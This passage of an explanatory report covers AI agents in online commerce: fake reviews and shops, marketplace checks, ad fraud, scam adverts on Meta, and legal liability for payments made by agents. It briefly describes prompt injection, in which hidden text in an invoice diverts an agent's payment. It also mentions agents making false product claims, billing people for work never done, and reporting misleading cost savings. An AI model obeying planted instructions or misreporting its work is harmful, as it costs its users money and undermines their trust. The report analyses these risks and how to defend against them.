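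Fake reviews were a large problem before language models could write them. British government research published in 2023 estimated that 11 to 15 per cent of reviews in three common product categories on shopping platforms were fake. Amazon reported blocking more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Neither figure separates reviews written by AI from those written by people. The Transparency Company, which sells tools for detecting fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024 and was highly confident that AI had written at least part of 2.3 million, or about 3 per cent. Detection software misses some AI-written text and wrongly flags some human writing, and some honest customers use AI to tidy up their English.

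The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024, including those attributed to people who do not exist. It also accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a feature that let subscribers produce reviews with invented details. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, citing the government's policy of removing burdens on AI. Enforcement now falls mainly on sellers, who far outnumber the companies that make such tools and are often abroad.

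Fake shops were already mass-produced before AI agents. In May 2024 the German security company SRLabs described a network called BogusBazaar that had used more than 75,000 web addresses since 2021 and taken orders from about 850,000 people. It relied on templates and largely automatic set-up. AI removes some of the signs that used to help buyers recognise fake shops, such as clumsy translations and the same product photographs on every site. Some AI-made shops copy those of real brands, and chatbots have recommended such copies to shoppers.

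Other shops sell real goods under a false identity. In 2025 the BBC reported on online shops that posed as British family businesses, using apparently AI-made pictures of owners and premises, but sent cheap goods from East Asia. Australia's consumer regulator received at least 360 reports about 60 such "ghost stores" in the first half of that year. These shops are harder to stop than those that send nothing, because the seller can prove delivery and the dispute is then about quality.

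Sellers of "AI-run store" schemes also target people who want to own a shop, charging them thousands of dollars and promising that software will find the products and produce a steady income. In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against several of these sellers, alleging that Ascend Ecom cost its customers at least $25 million and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit over a similar offer. According to the FTC, more than a fifth of Click Profit's stores on Amazon earned nothing, and Amazon suspended or closed about 95 per cent of them.

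The FTC objected to the promised earnings, not to the use of AI. A platform that charges $50 a month for tools and warns users that most shops fail does not make that promise, even if its users earn just as little. Anyone thinking of buying such a service would learn more from the share of existing customers who have made a profit than from a demonstration of how fast the software can build a shop.

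### Checks on new shops and listings

A new seller may face four kinds of check, and marketplaces such as Amazon can use all of them. A shop on its own website may face only the payment processor's checks and whatever rules its shop builder or web host enforces.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | Invented people and sellers banned under the same name | A real person paid to lend a name, or a genuine seller with false claims |
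| Payout delay | A shop that takes money and vanishes before the delay ends | A shop that promises slow delivery or sends something worthless |
| Listing review | Banned goods, copied pictures and prices that make no sense | A plausible false claim about a product the reviewer cannot see |
| Removal after complaints | A shop with enough complaints to show a pattern | Harm to the first customers, and the same seller's next shop |

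Identity checks collect details such as a company registration, a tax number, the owner's identity card and a bank account. EU law requires larger marketplaces to obtain such details before a trader starts selling. US law requires marketplaces to verify sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year, although marketplaces can check smaller sellers too. Someone who needs a week to build each shop is unlikely to run fifty of them to stay below that threshold. If an agent builds the shops, the same person could make 9,500 sales across fifty shops, with 190 sales each, and no shop would reach the threshold. To detect this, the marketplace would have to notice that the shops share a bank account, a device or an owner.

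Cheap shop creation also makes it harder to identify fraudulent networks by their similar-looking sites, which is how investigators often find them. Cera concedes that Polsia's first web pages resemble one another and attributes this to the models, which tend to produce similar designs. When thousands of honest beginners have nearly identical shops, a shared appearance is weak evidence of fraud.

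A payout delay needs no judgement about honesty, but its length matters. Stripe typically makes its first payout to a new business 7 to 14 days after the first payment. Suppose a fake shop takes $2,000 a day and promises delivery within three weeks, so that buyers start to complain on day 22. These figures are illustrative:

| Rule for releasing the money | Released to the shop by the end of day 21 | Still held |
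|---|---|---|
| First payout on day 14, later sales paid out after two days | $38,000 | $4,000 |
| Every day's sales held for 14 days | $14,000 | $28,000 |
| Sales held until a week after delivery | Nothing | $42,000 |

Amazon applies the last rule to many of its sellers. The delay means that an honest new seller has to wait for money it needs to buy more stock. The lamp firm could wait a month to be paid for a lamp it had already bought. A processor can shorten the delay once a shop has a record of real deliveries, though a patient fraudster can build such a record with small orders first.

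Listing review is limited by what can be seen on a screen. Software can find a stolen photograph by comparing a new listing with millions of others, but an AI-made picture has no original to match. Neither software nor a human reviewer can see whether a lamp will rust. The marketplace could ask for a safety certificate or buy a sample, which makes sense for products that can injure people but is too expensive to do for every jacket. Human review is also slow. At ten minutes per shop, one reviewer can check 48 shops in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 new shops a day would need more than 200 reviewers.

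Removing a fake shop has less effect when the fraudster can replace it for almost nothing. If a shop costs $1,000 to build, removing it before it has earned that much leaves the fraudster with a loss, but if an agent can build it for $20, the first order may cover the cost. Closing the bank account behind the shop or blocking its owner is then more useful than closing the shop, because a fraudster can't get new bank accounts as cheaply as new web pages.

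Each company may also count on the others. Cera said Polsia relies on the protections of Anthropic, Stripe and Meta while he adds his own. Each of those three sees only part of the business. The model provider processes the text, the payment processor handles the payments, and the advertising platform sees the advert. If the advert promises a handmade lamp and the supplier's invoice is for a factory product, only someone who can compare the two will notice, and a platform that runs the whole business is in the best position to do that.

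None of these checks is designed for an honest owner whose agent starts making false claims. The identity is genuine, the parcels arrive and the first complaints may take weeks. The owner can use ordinary software to compare every factual claim on the product page with the supplier's data sheet and hold back any that don't match. This would have stopped the false silicone claim, but it would not catch a false statement in a private message unless messages go through the same software. Invoices need a similar check. If the software sends an invoice only when it finds a matching order, an agent cannot bill a stranger for work it never did.

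## Automated ad fraud and scam advertising

A fake shop needs visitors, and its owner usually buys them through adverts. Other criminals profit from advertising without having a shop at all. "Ad fraud" is a loose name for at least three crimes, each with a different victim:

- Invalid traffic cheats advertisers. It consists of advert views or clicks that do not come from genuine interest, so nobody should have to pay for them.
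- Scam adverts cheat the public. They are paid adverts that lead people to a fraud.
- Takeover of an ad account cheats its owner, who pays for adverts that someone else runs.

These crimes often overlap. A thief who takes over the lamp firm's ad account can use the firm's card to pay for scam adverts. Criminals had automated all three before AI agents gained access to advertising platforms, so any assessment of agents has to compare them with the scripts, malware and templates already in use.

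### What fake clicks cost

Suppose the lamp firm buys 1,000 clicks at $2 each and 150 of them are fake. It has paid $2,000 for 850 genuine visits, or $2.35 each. If the platform later detects 100 of the fakes and refunds $200, the cost per genuine visit falls to $2.12. When an advert appears on an outside website, part of the money goes to that site's owner, who may be faking the clicks.

The Media Rating Council, a US body that accredits companies that measure advertising, sets the most widely used definition of invalid traffic. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) covers any activity that "does not represent legitimate traffic" and so should not be counted. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, for example with lists of known bots and data centres. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find, and includes clicks from hijacked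 computers, organised groups of paid clickers and falsified sales. Accredited companies must filter out the general kind, but the council only "strongly" encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind. An advertiser whose measurement company does the minimum may therefore pay for sophisticated invalid traffic.

Invalid traffic is not always fraud. The Media Rating Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent, which may be impossible to establish. A crawler that reads a page to classify it may also load the adverts, and those views are invalid although nobody cheated.

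Ad fraud was happening on a large scale long before language models. In 2018 US prosecutors charged the people behind 3ve, a network that had used more than 1.7 million infected computers. Advertisers had paid more than $29 million for adverts that no person saw.

An AI agent costs more to run than a script, so it is profitable only for some kinds of ad fraud. If, for illustration, an agent's visit costs 2 cents in computing and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, $2 per click and $10 per sign-up, faking views would lose money, because each view brings in half a cent. Faking clicks or sign-ups could be very profitable. This suggests that agents will be used to fake clicks and sign-ups rather than views. Agents are also harder to detect than a script that repeats itself, because they can read the page, fill in a form with sensible answers and take a different route each time.

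There was little sign of this by early 2026. In February, Azad and Waters (2026) wrote in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* that agents were not yet a main driver of abuse compared with established methods. Their employer, HUMAN, sells bot detection and would gain from alarm about agents, so their statement is more credible. HUMAN was seeing tens of millions of AI-related requests for adverts a week, and hundreds of thousands of requests a day from agents on its customers' websites.

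Existing filters may not detect well-disguised agents. In 2025 Adalytics, an advertising technology company, examined how a tool from Integral Ad Science, a large measurement company, labelled a sample of visits by bots. The tool labelled 17 per cent of visits as valid human traffic when the bots openly identified themselves as bots, and 77 per cent when they did not. Adalytics competes with Integral Ad Science for advertisers' attention, and its sample may not be typical.

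### When an honest agent clicks an advert

Suppose a user asks an agent for a two-person tent under $200. The agent searches, clicks a sponsored result, reads the product page and buys the tent. Should the shop pay for the click?

The council's 2020 standard does not settle this. It gives non-human traffic as a reason to treat a visit as invalid and lists automated browsing among the sophisticated types, which would mean the shop owes nothing. But the basic test is whether the traffic is legitimate, and the standard already exempts some legitimate browsing from data centres. This visit could meet that test, because the user wanted a tent and the advert led to a sale. The Media Rating Council's *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (2024) did not resolve the question either, since it dealt with privacy, mismatched advertising space and the treatment of individual sites and apps.

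A test based on the user's interest gives a sensible answer for the tent, but it is difficult to apply because a measurement company can see that software clicked but not what the user asked for. An honest agent may also click far more than a person would. If it opens ten sponsored results at $2 each and buys one tent, advertisers pay $20 for that sale, compared with $4 if a person opens two results and buys one. Nobody has cheated, but a click by such an agent is worth less to the average advertiser. Counting and pricing agents' clicks separately would deal with this better than declaring them all valid or all invalid.

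Measurement companies still apply their old traffic categories to AI agents. HUMAN classifies every major self-identifying agent as general invalid traffic, together with ordinary crawlers, and treats undeclared automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. If billing follows these labels, a shop that sells a tent to an agent through an advert pays nothing for the advert, and the website that showed it earns nothing. Websites would then earn money only from agents that pass for people, which discourages honest identification.

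Trade bodies are moving towards finer distinctions in how websites treat bots. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, published draft guidance on bots in May 2026. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* reports that one supporter of the draft wants graduated controls because, in the supporter's view, blanket blocking no longer works. PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts* reports that IAB Australia, a sister organisation, advises publishers to restrict live AI agents on pages funded by adverts, and advises brands to admit them to product pages. Under that advice, the tent shop would welcome the agent, but a newspaper carrying the shop's advert would restrict it.

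Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify, another measurement company, goes further in AdExchanger's *Advertising’s Next Audience Isn’t Human*. He argues that "invalid traffic" no longer describes all non-human visits, and that trusted agents need their own category. He also wants agents to identify themselves and independent companies to verify them. DoubleVerify could sell that verification, but the example of the tent supports his point.

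The Media Rating Council has not decided whether "human-involved" exposure through AI agents counts as invalid traffic. In July 2026, its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) listed this as a grey area. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the council's first draft rules on AI are due for public comment in early 2027 and a second set by the middle of that year. That is later than the council planned in July. For now, an advertiser has to ask each platform whether it charges for clicks by agents.

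### How a budget agent finds the fraud

Fake customers do more damage when another agent decides where the money goes. Suppose a firm pays for sign-ups and advertises on two websites. On the honest site, $1,000 brings 40 genuine sign-ups. On the fraudulent site, $1,000 brings 80, of which 72 are fake. The firm's agent sees a cost of $25 per sign-up on one site and $12.50 on the other. Each week it moves half of the honest site's budget to the site that looks cheaper:

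| Week | Honest site | Fraudulent site | Sign-ups recorded | Genuine sign-ups | Reported cost per sign-up | Cost per genuine sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 120 | 48 | $16.67 | $41.67 |
| 2 | $500 | $1,500 | 140 | 32 | $14.29 | $62.50 |
| 3 | $250 | $1,750 | 150 | 24 | $13.33 | $83.33 |

After two changes, the agent can report that the cost per sign-up has fallen by 20 per cent, while the cost per genuine sign-up has doubled. The fraudster did not have to attack the agent or even know it existed. Any system that rewards cheap sign-ups would produce the same result, and advertising platforms had such systems long before language models. An agent makes the changes faster and writes a plausible explanation for each one.

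Rewarding only completed sales that customers don't return makes faking much more expensive, because the fraudster has to buy something. It does not stop a fraudster from taking credit for a genuine sale by using software to plant a false record that the buyer clicked an advert shortly before purchasing. The customer has paid and keeps the product, so the sale passes every check. The shop can detect this fraud by switching off the suspected advertiser or website in a few regions and seeing whether total sales there fall.

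Credit also goes to the wrong source when there is no fraud. Only 8.8 per cent of visits that follow an AI system's mention of a brand come directly from that system, according to figures from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, reported in *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026). Shops often record the rest as visits from search engines or from people who typed in the shop's address, which can mislead a budget agent just as a change in the Meta Pixel's count can.

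### Stolen ad accounts

An ad account is worth stealing because it comes with a stored card or a credit line. It may also have a years-long record of honest adverts, which can make the platform less likely to flag new ones as suspicious.

By 2022, thieves had automated much of the work of hijacking Facebook business accounts. That year, the security company WithSecure described Ducktail, malware that targeted people who manage these accounts. It stole session cookies, which keep a browser logged in, so the thieves could get in without a password.

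Agents give thieves more ways into advertising accounts. A stolen connector token can also open an account without a password, and a successful prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent's write access without stealing any credentials. A platform's own agents can be a weakness too. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. The figure covers Instagram accounts in general, so it doesn't show how many advertisers lost money.

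Agents also make account takeovers harder to recognise. A login from a new place followed by ten new campaigns in an hour would normally look suspicious, but a legitimate agent may do the same on the day its owner connects it. The owner can help by revoking tokens that agents no longer use and by having the platform alert their own phone whenever someone gains access or changes a budget.

### Fifteen billion scam adverts a day

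The most detailed figures on scam adverts come from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud.

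The $16 billion figure includes adverts for illegal gambling and banned medical products, while the 15 billion figure counts each time a scam advert appeared on a screen, not the number of different adverts. Around 3.35 billion people used Meta's services each day at the time, so the average user saw four or five a day. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these higher-risk adverts, or roughly $1.28 per thousand views. At that rate, $100 taken from one victim covers the price of about 78,000 views, so a scam can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it.

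People who click on one scam advert are likely to see more, because Meta's system chooses adverts based on users' interests. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said the company later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. The fall in reports may not mean that people saw fewer scams, because users may stop reporting if nothing happens. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports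 about fraudulent messages.

Agents cannot have caused the scale of the problem in 2024, because Meta did not open its advertising connector until April 2026. They can, however, lower the cost of replacing an advert after a platform removes it. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* describes an advertiser called Senior Health Daily USA that ran 59 identical copies of one advert in 2025. Meta removed more than three-quarters of them but let the advertiser post the advert again. A platform can easily recognise identical copies, but making 59 different versions would cost about $8, based on the 14 cents per advert in Free Systems' experiment.

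In response to the revelations, in November 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked two federal agencies to investigate Meta, and in December the US Virgin Islands sued the company, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam adverts. One of the agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was already examining financial scam adverts on Meta's platforms, according to the documents. Meta had already set targets to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. Even if it meets these targets, more than half of the original share will remain.

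At a parliamentary hearing in September 2026, the Polish government demanded scam statistics from Meta and threatened to restrict the company's operations, according to Rzeczpospolita's *W Sejmie ostro o Facebooku* (2026). Speakers also criticised President Karol Nawrocki for vetoing a law to implement the EU's Digital Services Act in Poland.

### The Polish search for the suppliers

In October 2026, the Polish campaign 150% – Stop Scam told members of parliament that it had traced part of the infrastructure behind such adverts. Its founder, Rafał Brzoska, is a businessman in a long-running dispute with Meta over scam adverts that used his likeness. Rzeczpospolita's *Brzoska odkrywa rosyjski trop. Tak oszuści mają omijać zabezpieczenia Mety* (2026) reports that his team had stopped chasing individual adverts and looked instead for companies that serve many fraudsters.

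The search led to AIO Software, a company registered in the United Arab Emirates. It openly sells cloaking, which shows a platform's reviewers a harmless page and ordinary visitors a different one, such as a fake investment offer. The team also found links to Russia, including recruitment in St Petersburg. Brzoska says AIO promises its customers that Meta will not take down their adverts.

The evidence linking AIO to a particular scam is weaker. The team found AIO's tracking code on a page that a Meta advert led to. *Rosyjskie powiązania AIO SOFTWARE i oszukańcze reklamy na Facebooku* notes that this doesn't establish who used the company's tools or whether the tools were used in a particular scam. AIO also says it has a verified Meta app, but nobody had independently confirmed this. The campaign asked whether Meta had investigated the company, but its announcement included no answer from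 Meta.

The campaign also uses AI agents. Its ScamWatch system, which started in late August, collects adverts every day from Meta's public library of adverts in Poland. Agents and specialised models examine each advert's text and picture, the history of its web address and the connections between advertisers. Out of more than 8 million adverts, the system classified over 907,000 (11 per cent) as suspicious and nearly 26,000 (0.3 per cent) as very high-risk. A figure for scam adverts is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

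The campaign also cites an estimate by the Instrat Foundation, a Polish think tank, that scam adverts earn Meta about 760 million zlotys a year, or 37 per cent of its Polish revenue. Instrat estimates that these adverts account for only 10.8 per cent of advertising reach. If both figures are right, scam adverts bring in almost five times as much per person reached as other adverts. Higher charges for suspected fraudsters might explain some of that gap, but the gap is still a reason to treat the revenue figure with caution.

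### Ad review and advertiser verification

A platform can check the advert, the advertiser or both. Meta reviews adverts mostly with automated tools before they run, usually within 24 hours, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The review can include the page behind the link, and Meta may repeat it while the advert is live. Cloaking defeats this check if the fraudster can tell Meta's visits from those of ordinary users. An AI agent could do the review while appearing to be an ordinary phone user, which would make it harder to fool.

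Some scam adverts pass review because the platform's rules don't cover them. In 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its policies, Reuters reported, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rest included fake concert tickets and offers of 80 per cent off a designer brand. Better detection would not remove these adverts unless Meta also changed the rules.

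Verifying advertisers means establishing who is buying an advert and who is paying for it. Meta may demand extra verification from advertisers that behave suspiciously or work in fields that attract fraudsters. In the US it requires official ID and a postal address from anyone who runs political adverts. The Tech Transparency Project still found 63 scam advertisers in that category that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 adverts. Some used deepfakes of President Trump or Elon Musk to promise government payments that did not exist.

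An ID check can fail because a fraudster uses someone else's name, but it also does little good if repeated violations do not lead to a ban. In these cases, Meta had removed adverts from all 63 advertisers in the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. It disabled 35 accounts, six of them only after each had spent more than $1 million.

Verification is still worth having because it makes it harder for fraudsters to start again. With an agent, they can open new accounts cheaply, but they still need new people to verify. Brzoska's campaign calls for platforms to verify every advertiser to a standard like the one banks use, and to identify the real owners of riskier companies. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a narrower rule that requires advertisers of financial services to show large platforms that they are authorised to offer those services.

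### The platform's mixed incentives

Scam adverts harm a platform in the long run, because they drive away users and compete with honest businesses for space. But the platform collects the fee immediately and the victim bears the loss. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems are at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large ones were flagged more than 500 times.

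Suspected fraudsters below the 95 per cent threshold pay more for ads. For example, if Meta counts only half of a suspected fraudster's bid, an honest shop bidding $2 for an ad slot beats a suspected fraudster bidding $3. The fraudster can still win the slot by bidding more than $4, and Meta then earns more from the scam than it would have without the penalty. Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so the measure seems to have helped, although Meta still earns money from advertisers it suspects.

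According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk.

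Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows how much difference enforcement can make. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure. Meta evidently had effective tools, although the figures don't show how many honest Chinese advertisers the team blocked.

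Brzoska's campaign proposes fining platforms 150 per cent of the revenue from a scam advert and any adverts connected with it. If the fine covered only detected adverts, a platform would lose money on scam adverts once the authorities caught more than two-thirds of them. Including connected adverts lowers that proportion, which is one reason to look for shared suppliers.

### Accounts closed by mistake

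Stricter enforcement also catches honest businesses. Suppose Meta's system rates 1,000 advertisers as 80 to 95 per cent likely to be fraudulent, with an average of 88 per cent. If the ratings are accurate, banning all of them would remove about 880 fraudsters and 120 honest businesses. Pausing their adverts and asking for further proof of identity before banning them would spare many of the honest businesses.

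A small business can lose most of its customers when a platform wrongly bans it. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception in March 2026, then rejected her appeal a week later and ruled out another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

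Meta said in March that it would give AI more power over bans and appeals. It says its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10 per cent more violations. Neither figure measures how many mistakes remain. If staff wrongly closed 10,000 accounts, a 13 per cent reduction would still leave 8,700 wrongly closed. Meta also said its older tools were responsible for the five bans that The New York Times asked about.

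Account takeovers make wrongful bans more likely, because the platform may punish the owner for what the thief posted. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and complained to the Federal Trade Commission, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

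Using an agent can trigger a ban too. In November 2026, Joe Thomas, who owns an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, gave Meta's own AI agent, Muse, access to the firm's Facebook pages. Meta disabled the pages because it suspected that the agent was a hacker, according to *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026). Thomas did all his marketing through Facebook adverts, and his enquiries stopped for about a week. He got the pages back after a US senator's office took up the case. In his lawsuit, which the agent prepared, Thomas says he lost at least $25,000 of work and asks for $75,000.

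One lawsuit does not show how often this happens, and Meta had a reasonable concern, since a stranger's software in a business account can look much like an agent the owner authorized. But Meta could contain a suspected takeover by freezing the advertising budget and blocking new posts until the owner confirms the agent from a known phone. The existing page could stay up so customers could still find the business.

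## Who bears the loss when an agent pays or sells wrongly

Nobody can sue an AI agent or collect money from it. US law does not hold software liable for what it does with money, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, and neither does British or EU law. The loss from a bad payment or a false advert falls on the user, a bank, a merchant or the company that provides the agent. Most of the rules for deciding which of them bears the loss assume that a person made the decision to pay or advertise.

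### An altered invoice in Britain

RUSI gives a hypothetical example in which a very small British business lets an agent pay everyday invoices of less than £1,000 on its own. A fraudster sends one such invoice with a hidden instruction to pay into a different bank account, and the agent follows it. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved the payment. Suppose the invoice was for £900.

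The firm could get its money back either by arguing that the payment was unauthorised or by claiming under the rules on authorised push payment fraud, which cover customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a transfer.

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, but must do so in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank must refund the payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem.

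The bank will probably argue that the firm consented in advance to a series of payments covering all routine invoices below £1,000. The firm can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever altered an invoice. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients. A firm that told its agent to pay twelve named suppliers using the account details on file therefore has a much stronger case than one that told it to "deal with the invoices".

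The rules on evidence help the firm. The bank has to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. Even then, its record that someone used the firm's login does not necessarily prove that the firm authorised the payment.

But a firm that shows it did not consent to a payment can still bear the loss. Customers must follow the bank's reasonable terms and take all reasonable steps to keep their passwords safe. A customer who breaks these rules through gross negligence bears the whole loss. If the firm gave its agent a banking password, the bank could argue that this was grossly negligent. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects attention to focus on how the rules on consent, the bank's terms and liability interact.

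The firm is better protected if its agent works through a payment initiation service, a regulated company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts. The service must not change the payee or amount the customer specified. The bank refunds an unauthorised payment and can then recover the money from the service if the service is liable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects these companies to remain responsible for their systems when they use AI. Another law firm, Ashurst, raises the unsettled question of whether the provider of an AI agent that helps to start payments needs the same authorisation as a payment initiation service.

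### Can a fraudster deceive software?

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud. The rules cover individuals, charities and microenterprises (those with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). The rules apply only to transfers between UK accounts, so if the payment went to a foreign account, the firm would have only the argument about consent.

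For a payment to qualify as an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 6* (2024). The small firm here counts as a consumer, but its owner never saw the invoice. The regulator's guide to the rules, *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), adds that the consumer must have been deceived into authorising the payment.

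The regulator's documents do not settle whether a business can be reimbursed when a fraudster deceives its AI agent. The introduction to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (July 2024)*, the legal instrument behind the rules, describes deceiving "someone" into sending money, which is slightly broader than "a consumer". The guide is less helpful to the firm, because it says a payment made by an accountant or lawyer for a client may qualify if the client personally authorised it. By that reasoning, an owner who never saw the payment would not be reimbursed.

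The firm still has a good argument that deceiving its agent amounts to deceiving the firm. A company can be deceived only through whoever handles its invoices, and few people would deny that a fraudster who fooled a company's bookkeeper had deceived the company. British criminal law faced a similar problem when courts doubted that anyone could deceive a machine. The Fraud Act 2006 solved it by covering false statements made to a device, even if no human reads them. The reimbursement rules have no such clause, so a bank could argue that they apply only when a human was deceived.

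RUSI warns that payments by agents may be covered neither by the rules on unauthorised payments nor by the rules on payments that someone was deceived into authorising. The firm's advance consent could make the payment authorised, while the owner's absence could mean that nobody was deceived. The firm can claim under both sets of rules, and if the bank rejects both claims, the firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable.

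If nobody recovers the £900 from the fraudster, the loss falls as follows:

| Decision | The firm loses | Its bank loses | The fraudster's bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, with no gross negligence | Nothing | £900 | Nothing |
| Reimbursable fraud, with the maximum £100 deduction | £100 | £400 | £400 |
| Reimbursable fraud, with no deduction | Nothing | £500 | £400 |
| Neither | £900 | Nothing | Nothing |

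The firm's bank loses about twice as much on an unauthorised payment as on reimbursable fraud. A bank that expects to pay either way therefore has a reason to prefer classifying the payment as reimbursable fraud.

The government has not yet changed the rules. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main financial regulator, said it would consider whether payments by agents need new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026) asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation ran from 14 July to 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. The question did not mention the definition of push payment fraud, so a reform could clarify consent without settling whether deceiving an agent counts as push payment fraud.

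### The same fraud in the United States

Suppose an American consumer asks an agent to pay a $900 dental bill by bank transfer, and hidden text causes the agent to send the money elsewhere. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit.

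However, if the consumer gave someone their card or access code, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception even when a relative or colleague goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If the exception also covers AI agents, the consumer loses the $900, even if they had told the agent never to pay a new account.

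But an agent is not a person, so two other readings are possible. The bank could argue that the consumer made the payment with a faulty tool. The consumer could argue that the fraudster started the transfer, using hidden text instead of a stolen password. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that people who are tricked into revealing their access codes have not "furnished" them to the thief. That guidance gives the consumer some support, but it concerns stolen codes, and the fraudster in this case did not obtain any.

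Credit cards fall under different rules, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. However, use counts as authorised if the person using the card had apparent authority, meaning the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to believe the person had permission. Giving a card to an agent could easily create that impression. A cardholder who paid for goods that never arrived can still dispute the charge as a billing error without showing that it was unauthorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion among bankers and lawyers that also covered the differences between credit and debit cards.

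| What went wrong | US credit card | US bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's payment credentials | Cardholder owes at most $50 | Bank refunds most or all of the money if the customer reports the theft promptly |
| The agent buys from a fake shop that sends nothing | Cardholder can dispute a billing error | Usually no refund right if the customer authorised the payment |
| The agent orders the wrong size from an honest shop | Shop's return policy applies | Shop's return policy applies |

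Debit cards fall under the same federal law as bank transfers, but the card networks' chargeback rules also cover goods that never arrive. British and EU shoppers are better protected when an agent orders the wrong size, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether the mistake was theirs or the agent's.

An American business has weaker protection than a consumer. The consumer laws do not cover transfers from a business's account, and under state commercial law the business usually bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to.

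### The EU's payment rules

Britain's 2017 regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so the main question in the EU is also whether the payer consented, as Ashurst notes. But the EU has no general equivalent of Britain's reimbursement scheme, so the bank would not normally have to refund the diverted dental payment if the consumer's consent covered it.

A bank's name check could still help. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. The fraudster's account would probably be in a different name from the dentist's. A bank that failed to make the check could be liable for the loss. If the bank gave the warning and the agent ignored it, the customer's claim would be much weaker.

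EU negotiators have provisionally agreed on a new payments directive and regulation. Under the deal, banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but not those deceived by someone posing as a dentist or a supplier.

### Does access amount to authorisation?

The case for making users responsible for everything their agents pay can be set out in four steps:

1. The user chose to give the agent the means to pay.
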